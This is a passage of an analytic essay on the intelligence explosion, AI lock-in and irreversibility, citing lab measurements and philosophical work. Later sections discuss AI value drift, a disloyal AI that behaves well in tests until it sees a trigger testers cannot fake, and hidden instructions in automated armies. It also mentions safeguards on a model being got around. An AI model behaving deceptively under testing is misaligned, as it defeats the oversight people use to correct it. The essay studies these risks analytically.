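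The philosopher David Thorstad gives a broader criticism in *Against the Singularity Hypothesis* (2024). He points out that an intelligence explosion requires growth that keeps accelerating until AI far exceeds human ability. He thinks such a strong claim needs equally strong evidence, and finds that neither Chalmers nor Bostrom supplies it. He also gives reasons to expect a slowdown, including the growing difficulty of finding ideas, bottlenecks, physical limits on chips, and a tendency for performance to improve more slowly than computing power. Chess programs, for example, have needed exponential growth in computing power to gain rating points at a steady rate.

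In the chess example, whether progress looks steady or exponential depends on the scale. A player rated 400 points above an opponent should score about ten times as many game points as the opponent, and a player rated 800 above should score about a hundred times as many. A steady rise in rating is therefore exponential growth in the ratio of scores. Eth and Davidson avoid this problem by judging software by the research it can do, though nobody has yet measured that directly.

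They also reply to the point about physical limits, arguing that humans were simply the first animals on Earth intelligent enough to do science, so there is no particular reason for the limit to lie just above human intelligence. This argument allows for a long acceleration but does not show that one would occur.

Thorstad is right about the burden of proof, since a central estimate of 1.2, with a range that extends far below 1, does not justify confidence in an explosion. It does not justify dismissing one either, so someone deciding how to prepare needs to consider both possibilities.

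### Limits from computing power and experiments

AI researchers learn much of what they know by training models and seeing what works. If a company suddenly had a million automated researchers but no more chips, many of them would have to wait for computers to run their experiments. Past software progress may also have depended more on growing computing power than on the researchers, since each larger generation of hardware made new, easy discoveries possible.

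Eth and Davidson suggest several ways around this limit. Better software reduces the computing power each experiment needs, so the same chips can run more of them. Researchers can also learn from small experiments, as OpenAI did when it predicted some properties of GPT-4 from models trained with less than a thousandth of the computing power. AI researchers might also choose their experiments more carefully, find errors before a run begins, and stop each run as soon as the result is clear.

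These replies work only if small experiments remain informative. In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu used data from four AI companies to estimate how easily research labour can replace computing power. In their basic model, it could do so easily, but it could hardly do so at all when they assumed that useful experiments had to grow along with the leading AI models. The dispute therefore depends on how often a discovery made on a small model fails on a large one, which AI companies could investigate.

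Training time is a related limit, since improvements cannot arrive every week if each generation takes months to train. But companies could use some of their gains to shorten training. Eth and Davidson give the example of a 30-fold improvement in training efficiency, which a company could split between a training run three times shorter and a model ten times larger. They conclude that training time would probably delay an explosion but not prevent it.

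### The evidence from 2026

An intelligence explosion requires four steps, each of which can happen without the next: AI takes over research tasks, research speeds up as a result, models improve faster, and those models speed up research again.

AI has taken over many tasks, but Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* states that it cannot yet develop its own successor without people. The paper also reports that the company's engineers now ship eight times as much code per quarter as they did from 2021 to 2025. This is a weak measure of progress, since engineers may write more code simply because writing it takes less effort.

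Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposed three better measures in September 2026: how much AI research AI performs, how well people oversee AI agents, and how a company divides its computing power. The last would help outsiders tell whether a company was progressing faster because of AI or because it had given its researchers more chips.

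Even an accurate figure for the share of research done by AI would not be enough to work out how much faster research was going. If AI did 90% of a laboratory's work instantly and people took as long as before to do the rest, research would go ten times faster. But if researchers used to do that 90% while waiting for experiments to finish, research would go no faster.

Researchers' own estimates of how much AI helps them are not reliable enough to settle the question. In May, METR (2026) reviewed a survey of Anthropic's staff and judged that it provided little evidence about the overall risk from automated research, partly because of the small sample and the framing of the questions. In an earlier METR trial, in 2025, experienced programmers believed that AI had made them 20% faster when they had taken 19% longer. AI tools have improved greatly since then, but people may be no better at judging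 their own speed.

The best evidence about the speed of progress is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR's staff worked at Anthropic for 11 weeks, interviewed about 15 employees and examined internal data. They measured progress with Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines the results of many tests into one score. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), they estimated that the score had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8.

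METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the acceleration. It guessed that AI caused about 80% of the acceleration in October 2026, though other factors probably played a larger part in late 2025. AI still mostly played an assisting role. According to Globaia, METR found that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions of its own to the most important parts of training.

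The headline figure is less certain than it appears. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that the estimate varied from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on the method, and fell to 1.4 when METR included models from other companies. The tests mostly had clear answers, so they cover the kind of work AI already does best. Anthropic also withheld from publication most of the evidence that METR found most informative, to protect information that could help its competitors. Outsiders therefore cannot check much of METR's reasoning.

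Anthropic's safety policy treats progress at twice the fastest earlier sustained rate as a warning threshold, if AI is a plausible cause. In August, the company said in the public version of a report that AI had not yet doubled the speed of its research. According to Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, the company was less certain in the private version, and METR calculated a speed-up of 1.97 from one of its indicators. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR found it plausible that the mid-July models had already crossed the threshold, but agreed with Anthropic that the risk of catastrophe from them was low.

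On 29 November, Google DeepMind's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, said recursive self-improvement was a major factor in the company's recent gains (The News International, *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases*, 2026). He used the term to mean AI that helps researchers design, train and correct its successors. Faisal (2026) adds in *DeepMind Says Its AI Is Helping Build Itself* that Kavukcuoglu did not claim the process ran on its own.

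Kavukcuoglu also credited AI with speeding up Google's release schedule, but the four Gemini 4 models that Google released within about five weeks belong to a single generation and differ in how they balance speed and depth.

No company has yet shown that the speed-up compounds, with faster research leading to further increases in speed. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, calculates that a simple extrapolation of METR's result leads to superintelligence within a year if the acceleration compounds. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, emphasises that METR found no bottlenecks or strongly diminishing returns so far. But a single increase in speed is consistent with very different futures. Over the next three years, progress at a constant twice the old rate would equal six years of progress at the old rate, while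 progress that began at twice the old rate and doubled in speed each year would equal 14.

Progress has also sped up by a similar amount before. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* found that the best score on its index began to rise almost twice as fast in April 2024, which coincided with the arrival of models that reason step by step and greater use of reinforcement learning. So a good new method can, without starting a feedback loop, raise the pace about as much as METR observed.

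If r is close to 1, more data will only slowly reveal whether it is above or below 1. If the first doubling took 12 months, the first two would take 25 months with an r of 0.9 and just over 23 months with an r of 1.1. No existing measure of AI progress is accurate enough to detect that difference, even though only the higher value leads to an explosion.

### Which arguments need an explosion

The argument that one company or country could gain control over the others depends heavily on an explosion. Suppose two companies follow the same path, with r equal to 2 and a first doubling of 12 months, and one is six months ahead. At the start, its software is about 1.4 times as good as its rival's. After three years it is nearly five times as good, although the lead is still six months. If r were 1, it would stay about 1.4 times as good, and the rival would have much longer to catch up or get help.

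Other arguments depend on rapid change but not on constant acceleration. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) considers what would happen if a century of technological progress took ten years. At that speed, the Cuban missile crisis would have lasted 31 hours, and President Kennedy would have had 20 minutes to decide how to answer the Soviet ultimatum. People would not think ten times faster to keep up. A single large jump in the number of researchers could speed up progress this much even if r were below 1 and progress later slowed.

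The argument about jobs does not depend on how fast AI develops. An employer has the same reason to replace a bookkeeper with cheaper software whether the software took two years to develop or forty, although forty years would give the bookkeeper time to retrain or retire. Tivy's argument about humanity's displacement does not require an intelligence explosion either, and neither does the fear that a government could use AI to watch its citizens so closely that no opposition could form. That government would need reliable surveillance and machines that obeyed it, but not AI that kept getting better.

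## What would count as irreversible

Suppose a ruler uses AI to watch a country so closely that no opposition can form. The citizens cannot end the regime, but the ruler could by calling a free election. Whether this regime is irreversible depends on the definition, and philosophers and researchers who study the long-term future have proposed three that matter here.

### Almost impossible to change

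In *The Precipice*, the philosopher Toby Ord (2020) stays closest to the ordinary meaning. He uses "lock-in" to mean that key aspects of a civilisation's future become almost impossible to change. His examples are a world without humans, one without civilisation, and one whose civilisation survives in a terrible form.

"Almost impossible" has to mean almost impossible for someone, so the definition depends on whose options count. The surveillance regime is locked in if only the citizens' options count, but not if the ruler's count too. A group may also have an option that none of its members has. No Swedish driver could safely move to the right-hand side of the road alone, but the government moved the whole country over on one morning in 1967. AI makes the question harder, because engineers might design an AI to guard a constitution and never change it, even though it had the power to. Lukas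 Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman reject Ord's definition for this reason in *AGI and Lock-in* (2023).

Ord also writes of humanity losing its "potential". In *Concepts of existential catastrophe*, the philosopher Hilary Greaves (2023) finds a similar problem with that term. She imagines a world dictatorship that has about a 1% chance of falling and will otherwise last until humans die out. If potential means the best future that is still possible, the dictatorship has destroyed none of it, because it could still fall. If potential means how well things would go if humanity acted as well as it could, the dictatorship again does no damage, because acting well would include the dictator resigning.

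### Fewer likely outcomes

Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman define lock-in by what is likely to happen rather than what someone could do. They say a feature of the world locks in at a particular time if its long-run future was notably uncertain before then and far fewer outcomes are likely afterwards. This covers a ruler who could call an election but never will, because the election is as unlikely as it would be if the ruler lacked the power to call one.

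Information theory offers a way to make the definition exact. It measures uncertainty in bits, and a fair coin toss carries one bit. For outcomes with probabilities p, the uncertainty is

H = −Σ p log₂ p

which comes to log₂ n when there are n equally likely outcomes. Ten equally likely outcomes carry 3.3 bits and two carry 1 bit, so an event that cuts ten to two removes 2.3 bits. Greaves's dictatorship is just as easy to handle. If ten forms of world government were equally likely before the takeover, and afterwards the dictatorship had a 99% chance of lasting while the other nine shared the remaining 1%, uncertainty would fall from 3.3 bits to about 0.1. The small chance of escape hardly matters.

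*AGI and Lock-in* does not set a threshold in bits for lock-in, and bits do not measure how good the remaining outcomes are. Under this definition, human extinction and a permanent guarantee of basic rights are both lock-ins.

Whether something has locked in also depends on whose probabilities are used. If they were the public's, a dictatorship that had secretly made itself permanent would lock in only when people found out. An observer who knew everything might never be uncertain about the future, so nothing could ever lock in. Finnveden and his co-authors therefore imagine an observer who has watched millions of similar civilisations but still cannot predict the weather or the exact DNA of people not yet born. Nobody has that knowledge, so people can only estimate, for example, that there is a 50% chance that a regime has locked in.

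The three authors admit that their definition does not distinguish a rash decision from a well-considered one. Suppose a dictator permanently imposes a personal best guess about the ideal society, while another society debates for centuries, settles on the same arrangements and remains open to changing them. Both societies might go from ten likely outcomes to one. But if the arrangements turned out to be a terrible mistake, only the second society could correct them. Ord's definition captures this difference, so it is still worth asking who can change course, even if the answer does not settle what counts as lock-in.

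### Persistent path dependence

A process is path dependent if its long-run outcome depends on events that could easily have gone otherwise. Chance is often one cause, and *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) also lists the benefits of doing what others do, money already spent, and organisational routines. For instance, the engineer George Stephenson took the gauge of his railways from the wagonways of English coal mines. Later builders copied it so that their trains could run on existing lines, and more than half of the world's track still has it.

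*Expert Assessment* (2025), a study of AI's environmental risks, treats lock-in as a stricter form of path dependence, in which a past choice puts the alternatives out of reach. The philosopher William MacAskill sees no sharp line between the two. In Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025), he looks for effects that could easily not have happened, that would last for a meaningful fraction of civilisation's lifetime, and that change how good we should expect the future to be. His example is whether the United States or China becomes dominant after superintelligence is created. Even if the winner's system of government later changed dramatically, which country won could still affect how good the future is.

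MacAskill's condition about expectations excludes accidents that nobody could foresee. In Greaves's example, helping a stranger across the road changes who is born afterwards, which leads to a totalitarian takeover a century later. The effect is lasting and path dependent, but it gives nobody a reason not to help strangers.

MacAskill calls the definition in *AGI and Lock-in* the best he knows, so the two approaches differ mainly in emphasis. Both suggest calling a change irreversible if what it replaced is very unlikely ever to return, either because nobody can restore it or because the people who could restore it won't.

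### Inevitable, large, fast or costly

A change can be irreversible even if it was avoidable. Someone who burns a winning lottery ticket can't get it back, but could easily have kept it. Inevitable changes can also be reversible, as when winter ends each spring.

The size of a change is also separate from its permanence. Greaves imagines a sadist who creates an astronomical number of people this century, all in torment, after which the world returns to normal. The loss could be as great as that from human extinction, but it would not be permanent. The extinction of Steller's sea cow in the 18th century was permanent but made little difference to most people.

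A change can be fast, like a power cut, or last a very long time and still be reversible. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) points out that a collapse could leave societies without advanced industry for centuries without making recovery impossible.

High cost is the hardest to separate from irreversibility. *AI Safety as Control of Irreversibility* (Shu and Wei, 2026) defines an irreversible decision as one that would be very expensive to reverse, such as shutting down critical infrastructure or selling off large financial assets. This definition works well for deciding which actions an AI should never take without human approval, but it is too broad as a test of whether history has changed permanently. Cost makes a change permanent only when reversing it would take more money than anyone will ever pay. The people of Warsaw, for example, rebuilt their old town from rubble after the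 Second World War, at great expense.

Lock-in is also narrower than irreversibility. Nobody can uninvent nuclear weapons, but their invention probably made the long-run future less certain, because it added nuclear war to the possibilities. AGI's arrival could likewise be permanent and still open up more futures than it closed. A later event, such as one group seizing power, could then narrow them.

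### Five kinds of irreversibility

Irreversible changes also differ in how much people can still do about them. The table starts with the kind that leaves them most freedom.

| Kind | Example | What people can still do |
|---|---|---|
| Physical loss | A fire destroys the only copy of a book | Write other books and keep more copies |
| Knowledge that people cannot unlearn | Physicists work out how to build an atomic bomb | Control the materials and agree not to build one |
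| Dependence | A desert city outgrows its local wells | Give up the pipeline, at a cost that rises as the city grows |
| Entrenched power | A ruler commands an army that never disobeys | Hope that the ruler changes course |
| Extinction | The last human dies | Nothing |

Knowledge is permanent only if enough people have it. The Byzantines guarded the recipe for Greek fire, a weapon that burned on water, so closely that nobody knows it today. Dependence is unusual because no one has to choose it. Each new household in the desert city makes a reasonable decision, and there may be no single day when going back becomes unthinkable.

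### Testing the definitions on history

Agriculture is irreversible because wild food could feed only a tiny fraction of the more than eight billion people now alive. But it isn't a clear case of lock-in or path dependence. People in several parts of the world began farming independently, so it was probably going to happen somewhere, and no single event removed much uncertainty about whether it would. Farming's social effects have been less permanent. According to *AGI and Lock-in*, farming brought larger groups together, which favoured hierarchical government and probably made people more willing to accept hierarchy. But many farming societies later became democracies.

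The world came to depend on synthetic fertiliser within a lifetime. German chemists learned to make ammonia from the nitrogen in air shortly before the First World War, and in 1920 the world could have abandoned the process with little disruption. Today about half of humanity relies on food grown with synthetic fertiliser. Governments could still close the factories, so it is unclear whether this dependence is irreversible under Ord's definition. It is irreversible under the definition based on likely outcomes, because there is almost no chance that all governments will close them. Sri Lanka's government banned imports of synthetic fertiliser in 2021 and lifted the ban later that year, after farmers protested and food prices rose. The dependence could still end if biologists developed cereals that got nitrogen from the air, as beans do with the help of bacteria.

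Japan's rulers suppressed guns almost completely during more than two centuries of isolation. After an American fleet arrived in 1853, the government rearmed, presumably because it feared a conflict with well-equipped foreigners. A society can therefore give up a useful technology for a very long time if it has no armed rivals. Even in 1750, when someone living in Japan might have thought guns were gone for good, an observer who also knew about Western navies would have given the policy much worse odds of lasting, so it was never locked in.

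South Africa built six nuclear weapons and dismantled them around 1990, as war on its borders was ending and the apartheid government was preparing to negotiate with its opponents. Possession of the weapons was reversible, but the country kept the enriched uranium, and its engineers could not unlearn how to make the weapons.

The ozone layer is slowly recovering from physical damage. In 1987 governments agreed to phase out the chemicals that were destroying it, and scientists expect the layer over Antarctica to return to its 1980 condition in the 2060s. Chemical companies could make substitutes, so people could keep using refrigerators.

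In each case where people gave up a technology, they either had a substitute or no longer had a strong reason to keep it. Probably neither would be true of AGI. A substitute would need to do the same thinking at a similar cost, and rival countries would have a reason to keep their own AGI.

### Published weights

The clearest irreversible act in AI today is publishing a model's weights, the numbers it learned in training. Anyone with the weights and enough computing power can run the model. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), no one can roll back every copy once the weights are available for download. A developer can publish a corrected version but cannot make anyone use it.

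*A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) lists the controls a developer gives up when it lets people download a model. A company that hosts a model on its own computers can monitor how people use it, block abusers, improve the safeguards or shut it down. It can do none of this to a downloaded copy, and other people can retrain that copy, remove its safety features and pass it on. The *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) therefore treats the decision to release as a safety measure, and describes intermediate options such as limiting access to approved researchers. Developers can also put a watermark in the weights, which helps people identify a copy but not retrieve it.

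Publication also has large benefits. People can run models privately, adapt them to neglected languages, inspect them independently and rely less on a few companies. Some of these benefits exist because publication is irreversible. For example, once a hospital has downloaded a model, no company or government can switch it off remotely.

Publishing one model's weights rarely causes lock-in. Copies remain on people's computers, but most users move on to better models. In February 2026, the best open models were less than a year behind the best closed ones, so a typical release gives the public an ability it would soon have had anyway. An exception would be a model that could help someone do permanent damage, such as starting a deadly pandemic, before defences were ready.

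### The withdrawal of June 2026

A hosted model can become unavailable within hours. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public on 9 June 2026, along with Mythos 5, a version with fewer safeguards for selected cybersecurity partners. Amazon researchers found a way around some of Fable's safeguards and got it to identify flaws in software. On 12 June the US Commerce Department used export controls to bar foreign nationals from both models. Fortune (2026) reported that the order covered foreigners inside the United States, including Anthropic employees. Anthropic could not check its users' nationality in real time, so it disabled both models for everyone.

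Anthropic objected in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) that a narrow weakness did not justify recalling "a commercial model deployed to hundreds of millions of people". The government let some American organisations use Mythos again from 26 June and lifted the controls on Fable on 30 June. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the company had by then trained a filter that blocked the reported technique more than 99% of the time but also blocked more harmless requests. Fable returned worldwide on 1 July, after what Bove's *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (2026) described as a fragile truce.

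The episode proves that a government can take a leading model offline when one company controls every copy and obeys the law, but not that it can make an ability unavailable. Anthropic found in tests that several other models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could find the same software flaws, and those models stayed online.

### Whether reliance makes withdrawal harder

By 15 June, about 100 cybersecurity leaders had already demanded that the government restore Fable (Stan 2026, *100 cyber experts say Fable 5 ban hurts defenders*). European and Canadian leaders worried that American rules could cut off their countries' projects without warning (Martindale 2026, *US pulls the 'kill-switch' on Anthropic's Fable 5 AI models*).

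This is weak evidence of dependence, because Fable had been available for only three days when it disappeared, too short a time for any company to reorganise around it. The cybersecurity leaders argued that the ban disarmed defenders while a Chinese company, Zhipu AI, filled the gap with its own model. Their complaint is more like Japan's problem in 1853, when the danger came from being less well armed than others, than like the world's need for fertiliser.

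Some evidence suggests that deeper reliance is coming. Anthropic has announced that Tata Consultancy Services will give Claude to 50,000 employees in 56 countries, and that another firm, DXC, will build it into systems that banks and airlines rely on. Such systems are harder to replace than a chatbot in a browser. Shu and Wei describe how reliance could reinforce itself. An organisation gives work to the system that performs best for its cost, then adapts its other work to fit that system, which makes the system the natural choice for the next task. They assume this in their mathematical model and did not measure it in real companies. Few American adults used generative AI every day in late 2025, so most people could probably still manage without it.

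Reliance on AI in general may also make it easier to withdraw a single model. During the June suspension, Anthropic's customers could switch to its older model Opus 4.8 or to a competitor. Losing one model matters less as more companies offer similar ones, but losing all of them at once would matter more each year. No government has tried withdrawing them all. A bank or hospital could find out how dependent it is on AI by working without it for a week, much as hospitals already test their backup generators.

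## Whether AGI could fix the future permanently

Even a country that depended on AI for everything could elect a new government, rewrite its laws or abandon its religion. In *AGI and Lock-in*, Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman argue that AGI could make governments, laws and beliefs permanent too. They assume AI that can do every task at least as well and as cheaply as any person. This includes physical work, but the AI need not be superintelligent. Their argument has three premises:

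1. People could store a detailed record of almost any set of values for a very long time without losing any of it.
2. People could build institutions out of AI systems that would follow those values competently and faithfully.
3. If most of the world's economic and military powers gave such an institution enough power to defend itself, nothing would be likely to disrupt it for at least millions of years.

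The values could be reverence for a particular religion, a ban on certain weapons, or a rule that people must always make decisions democratically. The conclusion therefore applies to good governments as well as tyrannies.

The three authors say they are arguing about what is feasible, not what is likely. Engineers might be able to build an institution that lasted a million years even if hardly anyone wanted one. They consider the premises about storage and disruption solid, but are less sure that AI would stay faithful, because they can't show that they have found every way its goals might change. They are most confident that an institution could last millions of years on Earth, since it could do so by halting all progress. Lasting for trillions of years would require space travel and might bring contact with aliens. Leaving aliens aside, they think this too is more likely than not to be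 possible, and that the arguments robustly support a probability of at least 20%.

### Storing values without loss

Writing preserves laws and scriptures, but it leaves out most of what their writers thought. Nobody can ask the people who wrote the Bible about gene editing. But an AI could spend years questioning an institution's founders about difficult cases, and copies of it could answer questions long after the founders had died.

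Those copies would have to survive physical damage. Cosmic rays, for example, occasionally flip a bit, one of the ones and zeros in a computer's memory. The simplest form of error correction is to keep several copies and go with the majority. Suppose each copy has a probability p of being wrong, and p is 1%. A vote among three copies fails only if at least two are wrong, which has a probability of

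3p²(1 − p) + p³

or about 3 in 10,000. With five copies, at least three must be wrong, which happens about once in 100,000. Each further pair of copies makes failure about 30 times rarer, so a little extra storage buys a lot of safety.

In an online discussion of *AGI and Lock-in*, one of its authors estimated what it would take to keep a petabyte (a million gigabytes) intact for a billion years. The calculation uses a typical error rate for computer memory and assumes that once a day the computer resets each bit to the value held by most of its copies. With a single copy, only 0.4% of the bits would last. Three copies of each bit would leave about a million errors in the whole petabyte, and five would give a 99.99% chance of none. Keeping five copies at each of five sites, in case of earthquakes or careless staff, would bring the total to 25 petabytes. This much redundancy would be a heavy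 burden for all of an institution's data, but a small one for just the few AI systems that held its values.

These calculations assume that errors are independent, meaning that damage to one copy doesn't make damage to another more likely. Suppose all the copies are in one building, which has a 0.1% chance of burning down. The risk of losing everything is then at least 0.1%, however many copies there are, which is a hundred times the risk from random errors in five copies. Keeping the copies in separate buildings solves this problem, but it doesn't help if every copy has the same flaw in its reasoning.

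### Following values faithfully

Error correction protects data but not its interpretation. An AI might have a perfect copy of a constitution that guarantees a free press and still have to decide whether the guarantee covers a program that writes a million articles a day. The founders' recorded answers might not help, because nobody had imagined such a program.

The AI also has to learn about the world to be useful, and learning might change its goals. In people, values seem to be mixed up with habits, intuitions and ways of thinking, so new experiences can change them. If AI is similar, it could undergo value drift, a gradual and unintended change in its goals. Error correction would then preserve the new goals as accurately as it had the old ones.

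The institution would also need AI that had the right goals from the start. This is the alignment problem, which nobody has solved. *AGI and Lock-in* argues that a dominant institution would face an easier version. It could manage with AI of roughly human ability and take as long as it liked over safety checks, because it could ban any rival AI that was faster but less reliable. If people fail to solve even this version, the authors expect AI with other goals to take control, so the world would still not return to normal.

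They propose several ways to limit drift. The institution could keep its original AI unchanged and start a fresh copy whenever a hard question came up. MacAskill, in Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence*, compares this to a Supreme Court that could ask the ghosts of James Madison and Alexander Hamilton what the American constitution meant. The institution could also give several copies the arguments in different orders, to see whether they still agreed. It could regularly reset the AI systems that did its everyday work and test them in simulated crises.

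Tests could miss a disloyal AI that behaved well until it saw a signal the testers couldn't fake, such as the factors of a number too large for them to factorise. The institution would therefore need to supervise the AI closely whenever something unprecedented happened, or read its goals directly from its internal computations. The three authors think that reading the AI's goals is more likely than not to be achievable, if the institution chooses its AI partly for being easy to read.

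Majority voting is also much less useful for judgments than for data. Suppose a clever but mistaken argument persuades each copy of an AI 60% of the time. A majority of three copies will be wrong 65% of the time, and of five, 68%. Adding voters helps only when each is more likely to be right than wrong. Since the copies think alike, the same argument may well persuade all of them at once.

One participant in the discussion of *AGI and Lock-in* imagined a civilisation committed to producing as much happiness as possible. One of its AI systems finds an argument for a design that seems to produce twice as much happiness from the same resources. The argument is wrong, but none of the civilisation's AI systems notices, because they all share the flaw in reasoning that it exploits. The author who replied suggested reviewing important arguments under many different conditions. He said a civilisation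 could also forbid all its AI systems to do anything resembling philosophy while letting a few of them advance technology, though he thought this was a bad idea.

The critic answered that new technology often raises philosophical questions, so it might be impossible to stop either technological or philosophical progress alone. He also argued that how much value would be lost by making a civilisation permanent matters more than whether it can be done. If the only way to do it destroyed 99% of the value the civilisation could have had, its founders might not want it. An institution could reduce its risk of drift by no longer learning, but it would give up much of what most founders would want from the future.

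A more hopeful possibility is that there may be moral truths that any careful thinker would eventually discover, so that institutions with very different founding values would reason their way to the same conclusions. The three authors accept that this could happen. In that case, only institutions that refused to consider certain questions could lock in a wide variety of values, and whether an institution allowed free inquiry would matter more than who had founded it.

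### Surviving for a million years

Suppose an institution has the same risk of collapse, q, every year. Its chance of lasting a million years is

(1 − q)^1,000,000

and for this to be one half, q must be about 7 in 10 million. A regime with a 1% risk each year has an even chance of lasting 69 years, which is how long the Soviet Union lasted. A million-year institution would need a yearly risk about 14,000 times lower.

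Nobody could confirm such a low risk just by watching an institution survive. Even the regime with a 1% yearly risk of collapse would have a 37% chance of surviving its first century, so a hundred years without collapse would be weak evidence that an institution would last much longer. To be confident in the premise, one would have to examine each possible cause of collapse.

Natural disasters would be a serious threat to an institution that depended on people. Ord has estimated a 1 in 10,000 chance per century that a natural disaster will cause human extinction or a permanent collapse of civilisation. At that rate, the chance of avoiding such a catastrophe for a million years is about 37%. *AGI and Lock-in* argues that an AI civilisation would be much safer. Diseases would not infect it, and asteroids and supervolcanoes mostly threaten people by filling the sky with dust, which kills crops.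 Machines could run on nuclear power until the dust settled. But this assumes that AI could maintain the power stations and chip factories without human help.

People might also attack the institution. To prevent this, the three authors imagine assigning one loyal AI to watch each person all the time, although they think much less would be enough. They point out that renting chips with roughly the computing power of a human brain cost about $10 an hour in 2022. At that price, watching eight billion people would have cost about $700 trillion a year, seven times the world's output. If the price fell a hundredfold, it would cost 7% of 2022 output. The price of computing has fallen by a factor of 6 to 300 per decade, so a hundredfold drop could happen within a few decades, though chips are approaching physical limits.

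A dominant institution might only have to stop people from building weapons of mass destruction, forming a rival power or leaving for space without permission. The three authors are most uncertain about hacking. If the world ran on one institution's software, a weakness in it might let an attacker disable everything at once, which could not happen in a more divided world. Geographical separation does not protect against such a weakness, for the same reason that it does not protect against a shared flaw in reasoning.

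### Why past regimes fell

Many rulers have wanted to control the future, but none has managed it for long. *AGI and Lock-in* describes the main obstacles and argues that AGI could remove them.

| Cause of change | Example | What might remove it |
|---|---|---|
| Foreign powers | Hitler's "Thousand-Year Reich" lost a world war after 12 years | A single institution that governs the whole world |
| Ageing and death | A dictator's heir has different views | Medicine that stops ageing, or an AI that never leaves office |
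| Rebellion | Soldiers join an uprising or let it succeed | Robot soldiers and police that always obey |
| New technology | The printing press helped Protestantism to spread | A government that controls new inventions, or a time when nothing major is left to invent |

Experts disagree about how much the deaths of leaders limit how long dictatorships last. The economist Bryan Caplan, writing on Econlib (2005), considered succession the main obstacle to a lasting totalitarian state. He argued that such a state will fall behind freer countries unless its future leaders learn from them, but what they learn may destroy their faith in the system. He therefore feared any technology that solved the problem of succession, and any movement towards world government, because it would remove the freer countries. But Anders Sandberg, a researcher on the long-term future, found that the average dictator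 would stay in power only four years longer without ageing. The two views are compatible if most dictators lose power to rivals while a few very stable regimes change mainly when their leaders die.

AGI would probably make the biggest difference to rebellion. Even a dictator needs people to run the state and suppress uprisings, and those people can change sides. According to *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, a dictator with a loyal automated army and police force would no longer have this problem. But the army's builders could hide instructions in its software, or an enemy could hack it, so a few people might be able to seize a force that once required the cooperation of thousands. Automation could therefore make coups more likely at first and regimes more durable once someone had secured control.

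AGI alone would not remove foreign powers. A world government is technically possible, but the three authors do not claim that countries will agree to one. Their premise about disruption depends on that agreement as well as technology.

### Control without one world government

MacAskill adds several mechanisms in Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence*, some of which could work in a divided world. Two countries could sign a treaty and build it into the AI systems that controlled both their armies, provided each could inspect the other's AI. Neither country could then break the treaty, even if both came to regret it.

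Defence might also become much easier than attack. MacAskill thinks this could happen if people settled other star systems, because attackers might be unable to overcome a settlement light years away. Each group could then keep whatever it started with indefinitely, unless it chose to sell or give it away. If governments let people keep the stars they reached first, the most powerful groups in the early years of space travel might remain so for as long as civilisation lasted.

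The other mechanisms give people more control over minds. In one of MacAskill's examples, Stalin fills the government, the police and the army with digital copies of himself. Rulers might also be able to design their citizens, or at least the AI systems that made up most of the population, to support the regime. Such a dictatorship would hardly need surveillance, because nobody would want to rebel. People might even make their own beliefs permanent. A religious believer, for example, could remove their own ability to doubt and any wish to get it back.

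Most of these mechanisms require technology far beyond AGI. MacAskill expects that technology within decades because he thinks an intelligence explosion is likely, so anyone who doubts the explosion should expect the technology to take longer.

A reader of MacAskill's post *Is there anything we can do to make the longterm future go better* (2025) offered a simpler argument. Changes in technology, the economy and population cause many changes in values and institutions. If technological, economic and population change slows after a period of very rapid growth, society should become more stable even if nobody tries to make it so. This argument doesn't depend on detailed predictions about technology, but it supports only the conclusion that change would slow, not that any particular set of values would survive.

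### Lock-in escape velocity

A regime might not need all this technology at the start. MacAskill imagines a world government whose leaders can entrench themselves for only ten years. They use those years to make it very likely that they will hold power for another 20, and use those 20 to prepare for 40 more. He calls this "lock-in escape velocity". If this is possible, the point of no return could come before anyone has the technology for permanent rule, even if no one planned it.

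The idea has a hidden condition, which is that each term must be safer than the one before. Suppose there are ten terms, which would last 10,230 years in total, and the regime has a 90% chance of surviving each one. Its chance of surviving them all is

0.9^10 ≈ 0.35

or 35%, and it falls towards zero as more terms follow. If the risk instead starts at 10% and halves each term, the total chance of survival after ten terms is about 81%, and it stays near 81% however many terms follow.

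The condition is demanding because the terms keep getting longer. The tenth lasts 5,120 years, so even to keep the risk at 10% per term, the regime would have to cut its yearly risk from about 1% to about 1 in 50,000. To halve the risk each term, it would have to cut the yearly risk to about 1 in 26 million. Better surveillance and more loyal AI might reduce the risk this quickly, but new inventions or quarrels among the rulers could raise it again. MacAskill gives good reasons to think that some regimes would try to extend their rule, but less evidence that the risk would keep falling fast enough.

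The process could also help people avoid permanent mistakes. Forethought's *Bootstrapping to Viatopia* suggests that the leading country could pause AI development for one month as an intelligence explosion began. Its leaders might then extend the pause by another month, and later by several more. A short pause would be much easier to agree on than one lasting decades. But if each extension carried a 10% chance that someone would end the pause too early, a series of ten would succeed only 35% of the time, the same as for ten terms in power.

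### Decay and competition

Robin Hanson doubts that any ruler could fix the future permanently. In *MacAskill on Value Lock-In*, his 2022 review of MacAskill's book *What We Owe the Future*, he argues that immortality does not produce stable values. Cities and nations can last indefinitely, but their values often change. Software does not age, yet programmers keep changing it, and large programs usually become so complicated that someone has to replace them. Immortality does not give anyone control of the world either, since many immortals could compete with one another.

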